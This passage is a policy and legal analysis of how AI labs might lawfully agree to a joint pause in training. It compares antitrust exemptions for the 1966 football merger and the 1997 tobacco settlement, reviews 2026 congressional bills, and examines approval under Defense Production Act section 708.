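4. Verification. Inspectors need to know how much computing power each lab uses, which comes close to the cost information that the 2026 bill's information-sharing exemption doesn't let companies exchange. The figures should go to an inspector who reports only whether a lab has complied, and the statute should protect that arrangement explicitly. The government could also collect some of the evidence itself. The Office of Rep. Whitesides describes a Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act under which federal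 evaluators could ask developers how much of their AI development happens without human review.

5. Sunset. The cybersecurity act lapsed twice within a few months, and although Congress backdated one renewal, nobody could have relied on that beforehand. The statute should therefore protect existing agreements for a fixed period after it expires, perhaps six months, since the labs can't lawfully agree on such a period themselves. The 2026 bill has no expiry date, but a compromise version might well acquire one.

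6. New entrants. A company that becomes a serious competitor after the pause starts can overtake everyone who stopped. The letter should let it join on the same terms, and should let the others resume if it refuses and passes a stated level of capability. Foreign labs need separate treatment, because the 2026 bill excludes foreign powers from the companies it protects, and a lab that a foreign government directs and controls would probably count as one.

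## Two earlier agreements that waited for Congress

Two American industries have announced agreements that they could not safely carry out until Congress changed the law. The two professional football leagues agreed to merge in June 1966 and received their antitrust exemption within five months. The big cigarette companies agreed in June 1997 to a national settlement that depended on an Act of Congress, but a year later the bill to enact it had failed.

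### The football merger

By 1966 the National Football League (NFL) and the younger American Football League (AFL) had spent six years bidding against each other for players. Pete Rozelle, the NFL's commissioner, told Congress that some clubs had promised a single player more than the club took in from all its away games. He said owners in both leagues could see where the bidding was leading, but "current conditions offer no escape". AI labs describe their own race in similar terms. Rozelle's testimony is in the House Judiciary Committee's hearing record, *Professional Football League Merger* (1966).

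After two months of secret talks, the leagues announced on 8 June that they would merge. All 24 clubs would stay where they were, and the league would add two more by 1968. The champions of the two leagues would meet in January 1967, in what became the first Super Bowl, and a joint draft would end the bidding for college players. The AFL's clubs would pay the NFL's clubs $18 million over 20 years.

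The Supreme Court had ruled in 1957 that the antitrust laws applied to football, although it had exempted baseball. Rozelle thought the damages could exceed the value of every club in both leagues. He said he would recommend dropping the plan if Congress didn't pass a law.

The day after the announcement, a lawyer for the leagues wrote to Donald Turner, the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division. He promised that no money would change hands, that the leagues would take no positive step before January 1967, and that the plan would meanwhile remain "purely executory", meaning agreed but not carried out. He also promised that the leagues would tell the department about any interim step and reconsider the plan at the end of the congressional session. These promises served much the same purpose as the clauses on interim duties and a long-stop date in a conditional pause letter.

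Nobody had signed the merger terms. Kenneth Harkins, the committee's chief counsel, pressed Rozelle on this because it seemed odd to exempt an agreement that bound nobody. Rozelle replied, "We have an agreement, the 24 people have accepted it." Section 1 doesn't require a signature, so a plaintiff could have used that answer as evidence of an agreement.

Would-be club owners in Chicago had already sued for $12 million, claiming that the AFL would have given them a club if the leagues hadn't agreed to merge. Like the subscribers who sued the AI labs in September 2026, they sued over something the defendants might not do. A congressman asked whether a judge would find the suit premature. The leagues' lawyer, Hamilton Carothers, agreed, but said that going ahead with the merger might fix that problem.

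The leagues mostly kept their promise to wait. On 1 July Rozelle told the owner of the AFL's Houston club that he was as free to negotiate with players as before the announcement, and warned him not to tamper with players under contract elsewhere. But the AFL changed its playing rules and bylaws to match the NFL's, and the leagues put off the separate drafts they normally held in November.

The clubs also agreed to share part of the cost of John Brodie, a San Francisco quarterback who had visited Houston that spring. Carothers told the Justice Department in October that the clubs of the combined league would jointly contribute to his legal fees and to $512,000 payable after he retired. Clubs that were helping to pay Brodie had little reason to bid for him.

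The leagues at least told the Justice Department what they were doing. The department had "serious concern" about the plan but hadn't decided whether to sue when Congress acted. The football case is therefore weak evidence that a conditional agreement is lawful, though it does show that experienced antitrust lawyers let competitors announce one.

### Celler's objections and the tax bill

The Senate passed an exemption on 26 September without debate. In the House, the bill had to pass through the Judiciary Committee, whose chairman, Emanuel Celler of New York, also ran its antitrust subcommittee. Members had introduced 25 similar bills, but Celler was in no hurry.

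He recalled that football had asked for an exemption in 1957, warning that the antitrust laws threatened its existence, and had then prospered without one. He pointed out that when Congress exempted an industry, it normally set up a board or agency to do the work that competition had done. He wanted to know what would protect players and the public here.

Celler also worried about the bill's wording. It exempted the agreement to combine and any provisions "directly relevant" to it, which he thought might cover player drafts, territories and television deals. The leagues insisted that they wanted protection only for the act of combining. Celler answered that such a narrow exemption would be worthless.

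Harkins showed that the agreement wasn't finished. One clause guaranteed that fans around San Francisco and Oakland could watch all the away games of both local teams on television, but another let either team block the other's broadcasts on days when it had a home game itself. Rozelle admitted that this was an impasse, which the clubs had four years to resolve. Harkins asked why approving such an agreement wouldn't give the leagues a blank cheque.

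Labs would face the same question about a pause letter with a vague trigger, but settling every detail first would require them to share more of their plans without legal protection.

Celler's last recorded hearing was on 13 October, about a week before Congress expected to adjourn. Hale Boggs of Louisiana, a Democratic leader in the House, came to support the bill and called New Orleans "the prime candidate" for one of the new clubs.

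Supporters then bypassed Celler. According to *happy birthday saints* (2006), a post on the New Orleans blog Library Chronicles, Boggs attached the exemption to an anti-inflation tax bill that President Johnson supported. This moved it from Celler's committee to the Senate Finance Committee, where Senator Russell Long of Louisiana steered it to a vote. The Senate Finance Committee's copy of the bill's conference report lists both Boggs and Long among the negotiators who settled the final text.

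According to the blog, Rozelle told Boggs an hour before the vote on 21 October that he didn't know how to thank him. "What do you mean, you don't know how to thank me?" Boggs replied, and brought up New Orleans. A political adviser who was walking with the two men told this story to the businessman who had sent him to Washington to get a team, and the businessman passed it on, so the quotes may have been embellished over time. But Boggs had asked for the club openly eight days earlier. Sports Talk Florida's *The Modern NFL Started 59 Years Ago Today* (2025) describes Boggs and Long as the two roadblocks to the merger. The NFL awarded New Orleans a club on 1 November, and Johnson signed the law on 8 November, according to the Pro Football Hall of Fame's *Lyndon Johnson's Pen* (2014).

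The exemption, which is still in the U.S. Code, protects an agreement to combine football leagues only "if such agreement increases rather than decreases the number" of clubs. The leagues could easily meet this condition because they had planned to expand anyway. New Orleans began playing in 1967 and Cincinnati in 1968, which took the total from 24 to 26. The law also protected high school games from competing Friday night broadcasts, and it let football leagues qualify for exemption from income tax.

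Congress thus excused an agreement among competitors on condition that they produced more. A pause can't meet a condition of that kind.

Celler had feared that the exemption would cover everything the new league did, but it did not. In *Smith v. Pro Football* (1978), a federal appeals court held that the draft, as the league had run it in 1968, broke the antitrust laws. The leagues could accept this because the merger itself was valuable. Celler's corkscrew remark would be fair for a pause, because labs gain nothing from a right to agree to stop if customers can sue them for stopping.

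Basketball's two leagues asked for a similar exemption a few years later, and Congress held hearings in 1971 and 1972 (Routhier, 2016, *To Authorize the Merger of Two or More Professional Basketball Leagues*). This time the players had organised against the merger and sued in 1970 to block it. Congress never passed the exemption, and the leagues combined in 1976 after settling with the players.

### The tobacco deal of 1997

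By 1997 about 40 states were suing the cigarette companies to recover the cost of treating smokers. On 20 June the companies, state attorneys general and public-health advocates announced a national deal. The industry would pay $368.5 billion over 25 years (Wilke and Taylor, 1997, *FTC Sharply Criticizes Proposed Tobacco Deal*, Wall Street Journal). It would also accept federal regulation of nicotine, limits on advertising, and penalties if teenage smoking didn't fall by set amounts.

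In return, the companies wanted an end to the states' lawsuits and to class actions, a ban on punitive damages for past conduct, and a yearly cap on what they paid to smokers who won in court. The attorneys general couldn't grant most of this, because a state can't waive the claims of private smokers across the country. So the deal was a proposal for a statute, and the companies would owe the $368.5 billion only if Congress enacted it.

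The proposal also included an exemption from federal and state antitrust law that would let the companies confer and act together to reduce teenage smoking. They would need the Justice Department's approval for a general plan, but not for each step they took under it.

Three members of Congress asked the FTC to study the economics of the proposed settlement, and its staff published *Competition and the Financial Impact of the Proposed Tobacco Settlement* in September 1997. The report and the Congressional Research Service's *The Proposed Tobacco Settlement* both found that the annual payments would work much like a tax on cigarettes, so some rise in prices was part of the design. The FTC staff warned that prices could rise well beyond what the payments required, leaving the companies with substantial profits.

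Robert Pitofsky, the FTC's chairman, discussed the exemption before a Senate subcommittee in October. The FTC's *Prepared Statement of the Federal Trade Commission* estimated that manufacturers would keep about two-thirds of any revenue that closer coordination raised beyond the planned price increase, or about $2 billion of an extra $3 billion a year. Pitofsky asked whether the settlement needed antitrust immunity at all.

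The Los Angeles Times (1997) reported that the companies called the staff study "seriously flawed", partly because it assumed that they would reap all the benefit of higher prices. That objection was to the size of the estimate, and it didn't address the harder problem in the exemption. Higher prices were supposed to discourage teenagers from smoking, so an agreement to raise them would have served the stated purpose and also made the companies richer.

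A pause has the same difficulty, because holding back output is itself the safety measure. This would be a problem under the 2026 bill's exclusive-purpose requirement. Labs could also usefully ask Pitofsky's question about which parts of their plan would fail without an exemption. Sharing safety test results probably wouldn't fail, but a joint stop would.

### How the price rose in the Senate

Senator John McCain of Arizona turned the proposal into a bill, which the Senate Commerce Committee approved 19 to 1 on 1 April 1998. The bill raised the payments to $516 billion over 25 years, 40% more than the companies had offered, and was meant to raise the price of a packet by $1.10 within five years. It dropped the ban on class actions and punitive damages but kept a yearly cap on damages.

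A week later the head of RJR Nabisco, Steven Goldstone, announced that his company was abandoning the process, and the other big companies soon did the same. They spent about $40 million on advertisements attacking the bill as a tax increase. In May the Senate voted to remove the cap on damages, the companies' main remaining protection. Senators also added a tax cut for married couples, money for fighting illegal drugs and limits on lawyers' fees.

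On 17 June 1998, almost a year after the announcement, supporters tried to end the debate but got only 57 of the 60 votes they needed. The Senate then sent the bill back to committee, where it died.

During that year, the companies had settled separately with Mississippi, Florida, Texas and Minnesota for about $40 billion in all, as those states' cases neared or reached trial. After the McCain bill failed, those settlements gave the companies a model for dealing with the other states.

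### The settlement that needed no Act of Congress

On 23 November 1998, the four largest tobacco companies and 46 states signed the Master Settlement Agreement. The companies promised to pay about $206 billion over 25 years, stop advertising with billboards and cartoon characters, and give up much of their sponsorship. In return, the states dropped their lawsuits. Together with the four earlier state settlements, the total was roughly two-thirds of the amount proposed in 1997.

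The companies got no cap on damages and no protection from smokers' lawsuits, and the federal government got no new power over nicotine. The agreement also contained no antitrust exemption, because the states couldn't grant one under federal law. On the day of the signing, the two largest companies raised their wholesale prices by 45 cents a packet.

The signatories feared that companies outside the settlement would undercut them. The agreement therefore encouraged each state to pass a law requiring non-signatories to pay money into escrow, a locked account, for each cigarette they sold, in case the state later sued them. A state that passed and enforced such a law would not have its own payments cut if the signatories lost market share.

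Wholesalers, importers and smokers argued that all this amounted to a cartel, but three federal appeals courts rejected their claims on different grounds.

| Case | Who sued | What the court decided |
|---|---|---|
| *A.D. Bedell Wholesale v. Philip Morris* (Third Circuit, 2001) | Cigarette wholesalers | The complaint described an illegal cartel, and the states didn't supervise the companies closely enough for state action immunity, but petitioning immunity protected the settlement |
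| *Freedom Holdings v. Spitzer* (Second Circuit, 2004) and *v. Cuomo* (2010) | Importers of cigarettes from companies outside the settlement | The challenge to New York's escrow laws could go ahead in 2004; after a trial, the state won because its laws didn't require or authorise a cartel |
| *Sanders v. Brown* (Ninth Circuit, 2007) | A California smoker | Petitioning immunity protected the companies' settlement, and state action immunity protected California's laws |

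The reasoning in *Bedell* is the most useful to the labs, but also the easiest to misapply. The court was willing to accept that the agreement restrained competition, but it protected the companies because they had made the agreement with governments that were suing them, and negotiating a settlement with a state is a way of petitioning it. That reasoning does not protect a letter that labs sign only with each other, because no government is a party to it.

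*Freedom Holdings* shows how long such doubts can last. In 2004 the Second Circuit refused to extend petitioning immunity to the whole scheme the settlement had produced, and New York didn't win on appeal until 2010, almost 12 years after the settlement was signed. *Sanders* binds the California court hearing the subscribers' suit, but it would help only labs that had settled with a state.

### How far the cases carry over

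The football leagues found it harder than the cigarette companies to wait for Congress before carrying out their plan. The cigarette companies had mainly promised to pay money and accept new rules, and they could keep selling cigarettes until a statute passed. The football clubs had promised to stop bidding for players, something they did every autumn, so each decision about a draft or a quarterback raised the question of whether the merger had already begun. AI labs would face the same problem as the clubs, because they decide every few months whether to train a larger model.

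In July, football's lawyers proposed an exemption covering player drafts and territories as well as the merger, but by September they wanted it to cover only the merger. The tobacco companies' payments rose while their protections disappeared. The companies could walk away because Congress hadn't enacted the deal they had offered.

A pause letter needs to keep that freedom. Suppose its legality condition requires only that Congress exempt the pause from the antitrust laws, and Congress does so in a statute that also makes the labs liable for every accident involving their models. The condition would be met, and the labs would owe each other a pause on terms they never accepted. They could list in the letter the burdens that would release them, or rely on a right to leave before the duty to pause begins. The statute would still bind every lab, whether or not it stayed in the letter.

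The football leagues had no fallback except to abandon the merger, while the tobacco companies' fallback depended on lawsuits that the states had already brought. If several states sued the labs over harm from AI, a settlement might include limits on development, and *Bedell* and *Sanders* would give the labs an argument for immunity. But the states would need real claims, and a lawsuit that the labs had arranged to obtain a pause would look like a sham.

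Football and tobacco differ from frontier AI in other ways. Football's 24 clubs already belonged to two leagues, and Rozelle could get his owners' approval by telephone. Four companies sold almost all American cigarettes. Frontier AI also has few leading developers, but they don't belong to a common organisation with authority over them, and a new company with enough computing power can start competing with them.

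Both agreements were also domestic. An American statute could protect every football club involved, and states could collect escrow on foreign cigarettes sold locally. A lab that trains its model in China doesn't need an American exemption or have to pay into an American escrow account.

The football merger also had benefits that voters wanted. Supporters of the bill could promise a championship game, more clubs and perhaps a team for their own city, and the people who lost most were college players who had not yet signed a contract. A pause would benefit the public by avoiding a danger, but that benefit is hard to show, and the customers who would lose by it are already in court. The labs also have no obvious equivalent of the New Orleans club. They could promise a senator a data centre, but a pause would give them less reason to build it.

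## The obstacles to an exemption for AI labs in Congress

The football leagues got their exemption in five months because their supporters got around a hostile committee chairman. The tobacco companies' bill fell three votes short in the Senate. An exemption for AI labs would also have to get through committee and the Senate, and the president, who would have to sign it, calls the danger from AI a hoax.

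### Committee, floor and president

The rules of both houses give their Judiciary Committees authority over "protection of trade and commerce against unlawful restraints and monopolies". A bill whose main purpose is an antitrust exemption therefore goes to them first. The chairs decide whether it gets a hearing, and most bills never get one. When the sponsors introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act on 23 July 2026, each house sent its version (H.R. 9914 in the House and S. 5105 in the Senate) to its Judiciary Committee. PolicySoup's tracking page, *S. 5105 (119th)* (2026), lists the Senate bill as still in committee.

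The bill has supporters on both committees, including Adam Schiff, the California Democrat who leads it in the Senate, and two of its House cosponsors, the Republican Darrell Issa and the Democrat Ted Lieu. But members who oversee the antitrust laws tend to dislike exemptions, and they can cite official advice. In 2007 the Antitrust Modernization Commission, a bipartisan body created by Congress to review these laws, recommended that Congress grant exemptions rarely. It said those seeking one should have to show that their conduct would otherwise expose them to liability, and that it is necessary for a specific social goal that matters more than the benefits of competition. The commission also wanted public hearings, consultation with the FTC and the Justice Department, and an expiry date, so that the beneficiaries would have to justify the exemption again.

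The labs can easily show that a joint pause would expose them to liability. It is harder to show that they need an exemption, because Congress could order every lab to slow down instead. Altman made this harder still in September when he wrote that OpenAI needn't wait for an exemption to begin its safety work. The labs' best answer is probably that Congress could pass a short exemption long before it could agree on what a regulator should measure, and a pause to deal with a model that already exists can't wait for a bill that regulates every lab.

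A bill that leaves committee needs the votes of 60 of the 100 senators to end debate. On 15 September 2026, the Senate voted on the Clarity Act, which would have set rules for the cryptocurrency industry. President Trump supported it, the House had passed a version the year before, and the industry had tens of millions of dollars to spend on the elections. The bill got 49 votes, according to KMUW's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026). All the Democrats and four Republicans voted against it, many of them because they thought the industry was writing its own rules. The AI labs would face the same suspicion, and they would not have the president's support.

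Reconciliation, the procedure for budget bills, needs only a simple majority, but it is meant for taxes and spending. Republican leaders tried to use it in 2025 to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, and the Senate removed that provision by a vote of 99 to 1.

The president can also refuse to sign an exemption. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reported on 15 September that Trump thought existing powers were enough to regulate technology companies, which suggested that he wouldn't sign new rules for AI. He could still sign an exemption without contradicting himself, because it would remove a rule for the labs instead of adding one. But nothing he has said about the labs' fears suggests that he would want to.

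Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house. Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Even if every Democrat supported an exemption, which is very unlikely, and everyone voted, an override would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators.

### The attempt to use the defence bill

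Congress has passed a defence policy bill every year for more than six decades. Members who can't get a vote on their own proposals try to attach them to it, because few colleagues want to vote against a defence bill over an unrelated clause. Supporters of the AI exemption tried to attach it to the defence bill before they had introduced their own bill.

On 18 June 2026 Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, proposed adding the exemption to the House's defence bill. His text, in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), was already broad enough to cover a joint limit on training, but it protected the labs less than the bill that followed in July. The labs would have had to notify the FTC as well as the attorney general, and either could have ended the protection by determining that the labs weren't acting in good faith. A pause letter that relied on such a law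 could therefore have lost its protection if the current FTC chairman doubted the labs' good faith.

The Rules Committee decides which amendments the House may debate. E&E News' *House blocks NDAA wind permitting amendments* reports that it allowed more than 300 and blocked others. Latta's amendment seems to have been among those it blocked, since his name doesn't appear between Langworthy and Lee in the list of amendments in the House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800*.

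In the Senate, Schiff and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, filed a similar amendment on 13 July 2026, one of 108 listed in that day's Congressional Record. The Senate ordered it "to lie on the table", which only means that senators could call it up later. They couldn't do so that week because on 14 July Senate Democrats, who opposed the war with Iran, refused to begin debate on the defence bill, as CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections* (2026) reports. The exemption was therefore delayed by a dispute unrelated to AI.

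Senators could also try to add the exemption to the defence bill through the "manager's amendment", in which the leaders of the Armed Services Committee gather agreed changes so that each one doesn't need a separate vote. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Jim Banks's office, describes three bills on chip exports to China that were due to go into this amendment. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow version of the exemption in the defence legislation earlier in the year, before further negotiations. They had probably lost it by the time the story appeared on 17 September, since the headline uses the word "sought".

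The timing was also unlucky. In July, the sponsors presented the exemption as protection against China, particularly against distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the answers of a better one. *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a one-page summary from Senator Adam Schiff's office, cites Anthropic's finding that Chinese labs had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. It says companies could share information and assistance, but doesn't mention delaying AI. The accompanying press release, *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), mentions delaying only the deployment of high-risk models, although the bill also covers development and training. After Amodei's essay in September, discussion focused on delay.

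By mid-October the full House had passed its defence bill, but in the Senate only the Armed Services Committee had approved one, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). When the full Senate has not passed its own bill, a small group of leaders usually writes a compromise and puts it to both houses. They were still negotiating on 1 December. Lau and colleagues describe lawmakers trying to add AI provisions, but these all concerned chip exports, which had become a more urgent issue after a scandal over Nvidia's chief executive and a suspected Chinese agent. On 18 November the Senate had only three weeks of session left, according to CBS News' *Thune says it's still an "open question"*. The negotiators could still have added the exemption, since they may include provisions that neither house has passed, but there was little sign that anyone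 with enough influence was asking them to.

### The newspaper publishers' exemption

Newspaper publishers got further in 2022 but still failed to win an exemption. The Journalism Competition and Preservation Act would have let them bargain jointly with Google and Facebook over payment for news for a limited period. Such joint bargaining is normally price fixing. The lead Senate sponsors were Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican.

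The Senate Judiciary Committee took the bill up on 8 September 2022. Ted Cruz won a vote to add language about how platforms moderate content, and Klobuchar withdrew the bill. The two senators reached a compromise, and two weeks later the committee approved the bill by 15 to 7. With the Congress about to end, supporters tried to add it to the defence bill. On 5 December Facebook's owner, Meta, threatened to remove news from its platform if the proposal passed. Civil-liberties groups and technology trade associations objected too. The next day the negotiators published the final defence bill without it, and the proposal expired in January. Its sponsors tried again in 2023 and won another committee vote, but the full Senate never voted on it.

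The publishers had a committee majority and a sympathetic story about small newspapers facing giant platforms, and the labs have neither. But the labs do have the support of some of the publishers' old opponents, including Google, which fought the publishers' exemption and endorses this one. That support matters a good deal because Congress usually drops a provision from a defence bill when someone powerful threatens to obstruct the bill over it.

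White House support isn't enough to get a provision into a bill, either. In December 2025 David Sacks, then the president's AI adviser, led a late push to add a ban on state AI regulation to that year's defence bill, according to Insurance Journal (2025). Republican leaders backed him, but members of the defence committees resisted. MeriTalk reports that the final text left the ban out.

### The charge of regulatory capture

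Critics use the term "regulatory capture" when companies get the government to make rules that mainly serve those companies. In an October 2025 post on X, Sacks accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He was talking about regulation, eleven months before Amodei asked for a waiver, but the exemption now faces the same suspicion.

Trump rejects the labs' premise. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* quotes him as calling the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity "a HOAX". If that danger doesn't exist, the labs are only asking for permission to form a cartel.

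On 15 September Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for safety regulation while also seeking antitrust exemptions to agree on limits, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Three weeks later Koenig reported that the administration was calling the request "moat-digging". Ferguson has a point, because one might expect a lab that really wants regulation to ask for nothing else. The labs can answer that an exemption would cover the time before regulation arrives. Amodei's November essay asks Congress to set limits directly, which has weakened the charge of insincerity, at least against Anthropic.

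Opposition also comes from people who disagree with Trump about most things. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden, said in 2023 that there was "no AI exemption to the laws on the books". She was warning companies in general, not discussing a pause, but the principle would apply to one. The blog post *Smackdown for AI companies seeking ‘antitrust exemption’* (Mark, 2026) reports criticism from two Republican senators on the same day as Ferguson's remarks. PYMNTS, citing The Hill, reports that lawmakers, regulators and some smaller technology companies wondered whether a waiver would strengthen the largest developers.

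Hanley and Rao, the critics in Washington Monthly who call the request a ruse, propose a structure for safety talks to use "until real leadership arrives in Washington". Talks are the easier half of the problem, and careful rules about agendas, lawyers and outside observers could make them safer still. But no meeting procedure makes it lawful for the labs to agree that they will all stop training.

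The strength of the capture objection depends on what the labs would be allowed to do to companies that don't sign. Suppose five leading labs pause large training runs for six months under an exemption. A start-up that stays out can keep training and gets six months to catch up, which helps it compete with them. Customers of both the start-up and the labs may get worse products in the meantime. The objection becomes much stronger if the labs can also cut off the start-up's computing power, which the July bill's wording arguably allows, or if they persuade the government to bind everyone to a standard that only they can afford to meet. A mandate is therefore more useful than a bare exemption to a company trying to exclude rivals, though most of the critics object to the exemption.

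A pause could still serve the leading labs' commercial interests. These labs, which have most of the paying customers, would save on training costs and stop competing with each other for a while. A pause could also preserve their ranking long enough for their advantages in data and distribution to grow. Congress has no good way to predict whether a given pause would have these effects, and it can't rely on the labs for an impartial answer.

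### The replies of those who want a narrow waiver

The most detailed defence of the bill is an article in Just Security, whose contributors had drafted their own proposal the year before. They argue that company lawyers, unsure what antitrust law allows, keep researchers from discussing security problems with their counterparts at other labs. They add that small companies suffer most from this uncertainty because they can least afford legal advice.

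Their best evidence that antitrust law deters cooperation is testimony by Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's safety body. He said that, because of antitrust law, members had been cautious about even discussing how to identify distillation and hadn't discussed how to counter it at all. He also said that the American lead over foreign models had shrunk from between 12 and 18 months to between four and six, partly because of distillation. This is better evidence than the usual general complaint, though it comes from the head of an organisation whose members would benefit from an exemption.

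The defenders answer the concern about capture by pointing to the bill's conditions, especially that labs must prove good faith and send notice before any joint delay. They add that the protection is also open to companies outside the forum, which has no start-up members. This is a fair reply to the complaint that the exemption is a private privilege, but it doesn't help a small company that the large ones don't invite to their meetings.

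These arguments, like the 2015 cybersecurity law, suit information sharing better than a pause. The bill's sponsors have also mostly argued for sharing, and a senator who accepts their argument has no particular reason to support a joint pause.

The sponsors may not accept a joint stop. In the press release from Senator Adam Schiff's office, Banks's argument for the bill begins from the AI race with China, which he says America must not lose. He would presumably be unhappy if American labs used his exemption to stop for a year. Some of the bill's endorsers, such as the Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause in 2023, would welcome it. The coalition can hold together despite this disagreement as long as nobody asks what the clause on delay is for. The labs' public requests in September raised that question, and dropping the clause is now an easy way to save the rest of the bill.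 The exemption that a conditional pause letter depended on would then cover talks between the labs but not a joint stop.

Among the leading labs, only Google appears in the list of endorsers.

### The bills in December 2026

None of the bills that bear on a pause had become law by early December.

| Bill | Main backers | What it would do | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act | Schiff and Banks; Latta and Whitesides | Exempt some joint delays | With the Judiciary Committees |
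| FRONTIER Act | Trahan, at first with Obernolte | Regulate the largest developers | Trahan is rewriting it |
| MONITOR Act | Schiff | Require approval before release | Put forward, not enacted |
| SAFE AI Act | Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer | Allow the government to require limits on pace | Discussion draft |

Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. It covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. On 19 November, Trahan released an outline of a new version that would let states keep stricter laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the full text wasn't out ten days later, and Lau and colleagues add that Obernolte hadn't signed on to the changes. The bill may therefore enter the next Congress without its Republican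 author. Hashim and colleagues, who compared the three regulatory bills in December, found one Republican backer for the SAFE AI draft, Celeste Maloy of Utah.

Reuters reported in September that the Senate majority leader, John Thune, was separately discussing a bill with Cruz and Klobuchar, who had clashed over the publishers' exemption four years earlier. The bill would let the commerce secretary ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable care. Reuters gave it "long odds" of becoming law, and the terms Reuters described didn't include an antitrust exemption.

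### What happens on 3 January 2027

The 119th Congress ends at noon on 3 January 2027, and every bill it hasn't passed dies then. Supporters can reintroduce the text the next day, but it gets a new number, the cosponsors have to sign up again, and the committees start over. The committees' work in 2026 still helps, because members who studied the proposal will already be familiar with it.

The new Congress will be friendlier to AI regulation, with Democrats controlling both houses. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (18 November 2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects Democrats to press for laws on frontier safety, but calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain because the president is from the other party. It expected the outgoing Congress to act, if at all, on chip exports.

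A friendlier attitude to regulation doesn't necessarily extend to exemptions, which many Democrats dislike. Trahan and Schiff support both regulation and exemptions, so they could add an exemption for joint delay to a larger safety bill. This would partly answer Ferguson's complaint, because the labs would accept public rules in return for permission to cooperate. It would also involve more committees, because the Judiciary Committees would keep the exemption but others have claims on the rest of the bill. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee leaders are already lobbying against a special AI panel to protect their jurisdiction. A larger bill can also pick up many burdens on its way through Congress, as the tobacco bill did.

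Members who want to work on the subject are at least better organised now. In November more than two dozen House members formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Two of its three leaders, the Democrat George Whitesides and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, also back the exemption bill.

If the labs sign a pause letter in December that makes their duty to pause depend on the passage of "H.R. 9914", the condition can never be met after Congress turns over on 3 January, even if the new Congress passes identical text under another number in March. A letter that names a bill should therefore add "or any later Act with the same effect" and let the lawyer who certifies the condition decide what counts as the same effect.

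A long-stop date of 31 December 2028, as in the specimen clause, gives the labs almost the whole of the 120th Congress, which ends three days later. But Trump's term runs until 20 January 2029. If he won't sign an exemption, and two-thirds of each house won't override his veto, the letter will lapse almost three weeks before his successor can sign one. Labs that expect this could choose a date in 2030, though this would keep a pause agreement on file for longer. They could also look for an approval that some official can give under existing law.

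## Formal approval under statutes already in force

The broadest approval power already in force is section 708 of the Defense Production Act of 1950. Companies that join an agreement under section 708 gain a defence against federal, state and private antitrust suits, which is what the specimen letter's legality condition requires. If the section covers a halt to AI training, the labs don't need a new law.

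The original version of the section gave "sweeping antitrust immunity" to anything the president requested under a voluntary agreement, according to the law firm White & Case (2020). Congress rewrote the section in 1975, and companies now have to follow a procedure that involves several officials.

### The steps to an approval

The U.S. Code sets out the procedure, which comes down to six steps.

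1. Finding. The president finds that the country's defence, or its preparations for defence, may face "a direct threat".
2. Sponsor. The president may delegate the work to an official whom the Senate has confirmed. The sponsor must consult the attorney general and the FTC at least ten days before approaching any company, and needs the attorney general's permission to approach them.
3. Rules. The sponsor issues rules for making and carrying out agreements, after public comment and with the attorney general's approval.
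4. Meetings. The sponsor chairs the meetings that draft the agreement, and the Justice Department and the FTC take part. The public gets seven days' notice and may attend unless the subject is secret or commercially confidential. Somebody keeps a verbatim transcript.
5. Approval. The sponsor certifies in writing that the agreement is necessary and sends it to Congress. The attorney general, after consulting the FTC's chairman, publishes a written finding that no less anticompetitive agreement would reasonably achieve the purpose, and that having no agreement wouldn't either.
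6. Supervision. A federal employee attends the companies' later meetings, and the companies open their records to the government. The agreement expires after five years unless the officials renew it.

The first two steps can be quick. In a memorandum of 11 June 2026 (Federal Register, 2026), President Trump found in a few sentences that bottlenecks in the munitions industry might impair national defence and delegated his powers to the secretary of war. The third step needn't take long either, because the Department of Homeland Security already has general rules that other sponsors can use.

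The attorney general has a veto, but the FTC's chairman, who is suspicious of the labs' motives, has only a right to be consulted.

### What the participants gain

A participant can raise the defence in any civil or criminal case under the federal antitrust laws "or any similar law of any State". It covers the official drafting meetings as well as the finished agreement, so the labs could discuss a shared cap on computing power in those meetings with much less risk than in private.

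The company has to prove that it followed the rules and that its conduct fell within the approved agreement. It loses the defence if the plaintiff shows that its purpose was to violate the antitrust laws. It also loses if the president's designee didn't actively supervise the agreement, even if the lab itself did everything required. Mondaq's *Antitrust Exemptions For Competitor Collaborations In The Spotlight* found no published court decisions on the defence, so it is unclear how much supervision is enough.

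The wording is also a problem for a pause letter, because the defence covers a voluntary agreement "initiated by the President". If five labs write and sign a letter and then ask an official to approve it, they have initiated it themselves. The legality of signing would still depend on the argument that a promise to act only with permission is lawful. The labs would do better to promise only that each will join a section 708 agreement if the government opens one, and to leave the terms to the official meetings, though those terms might differ from what the labs had in mind.

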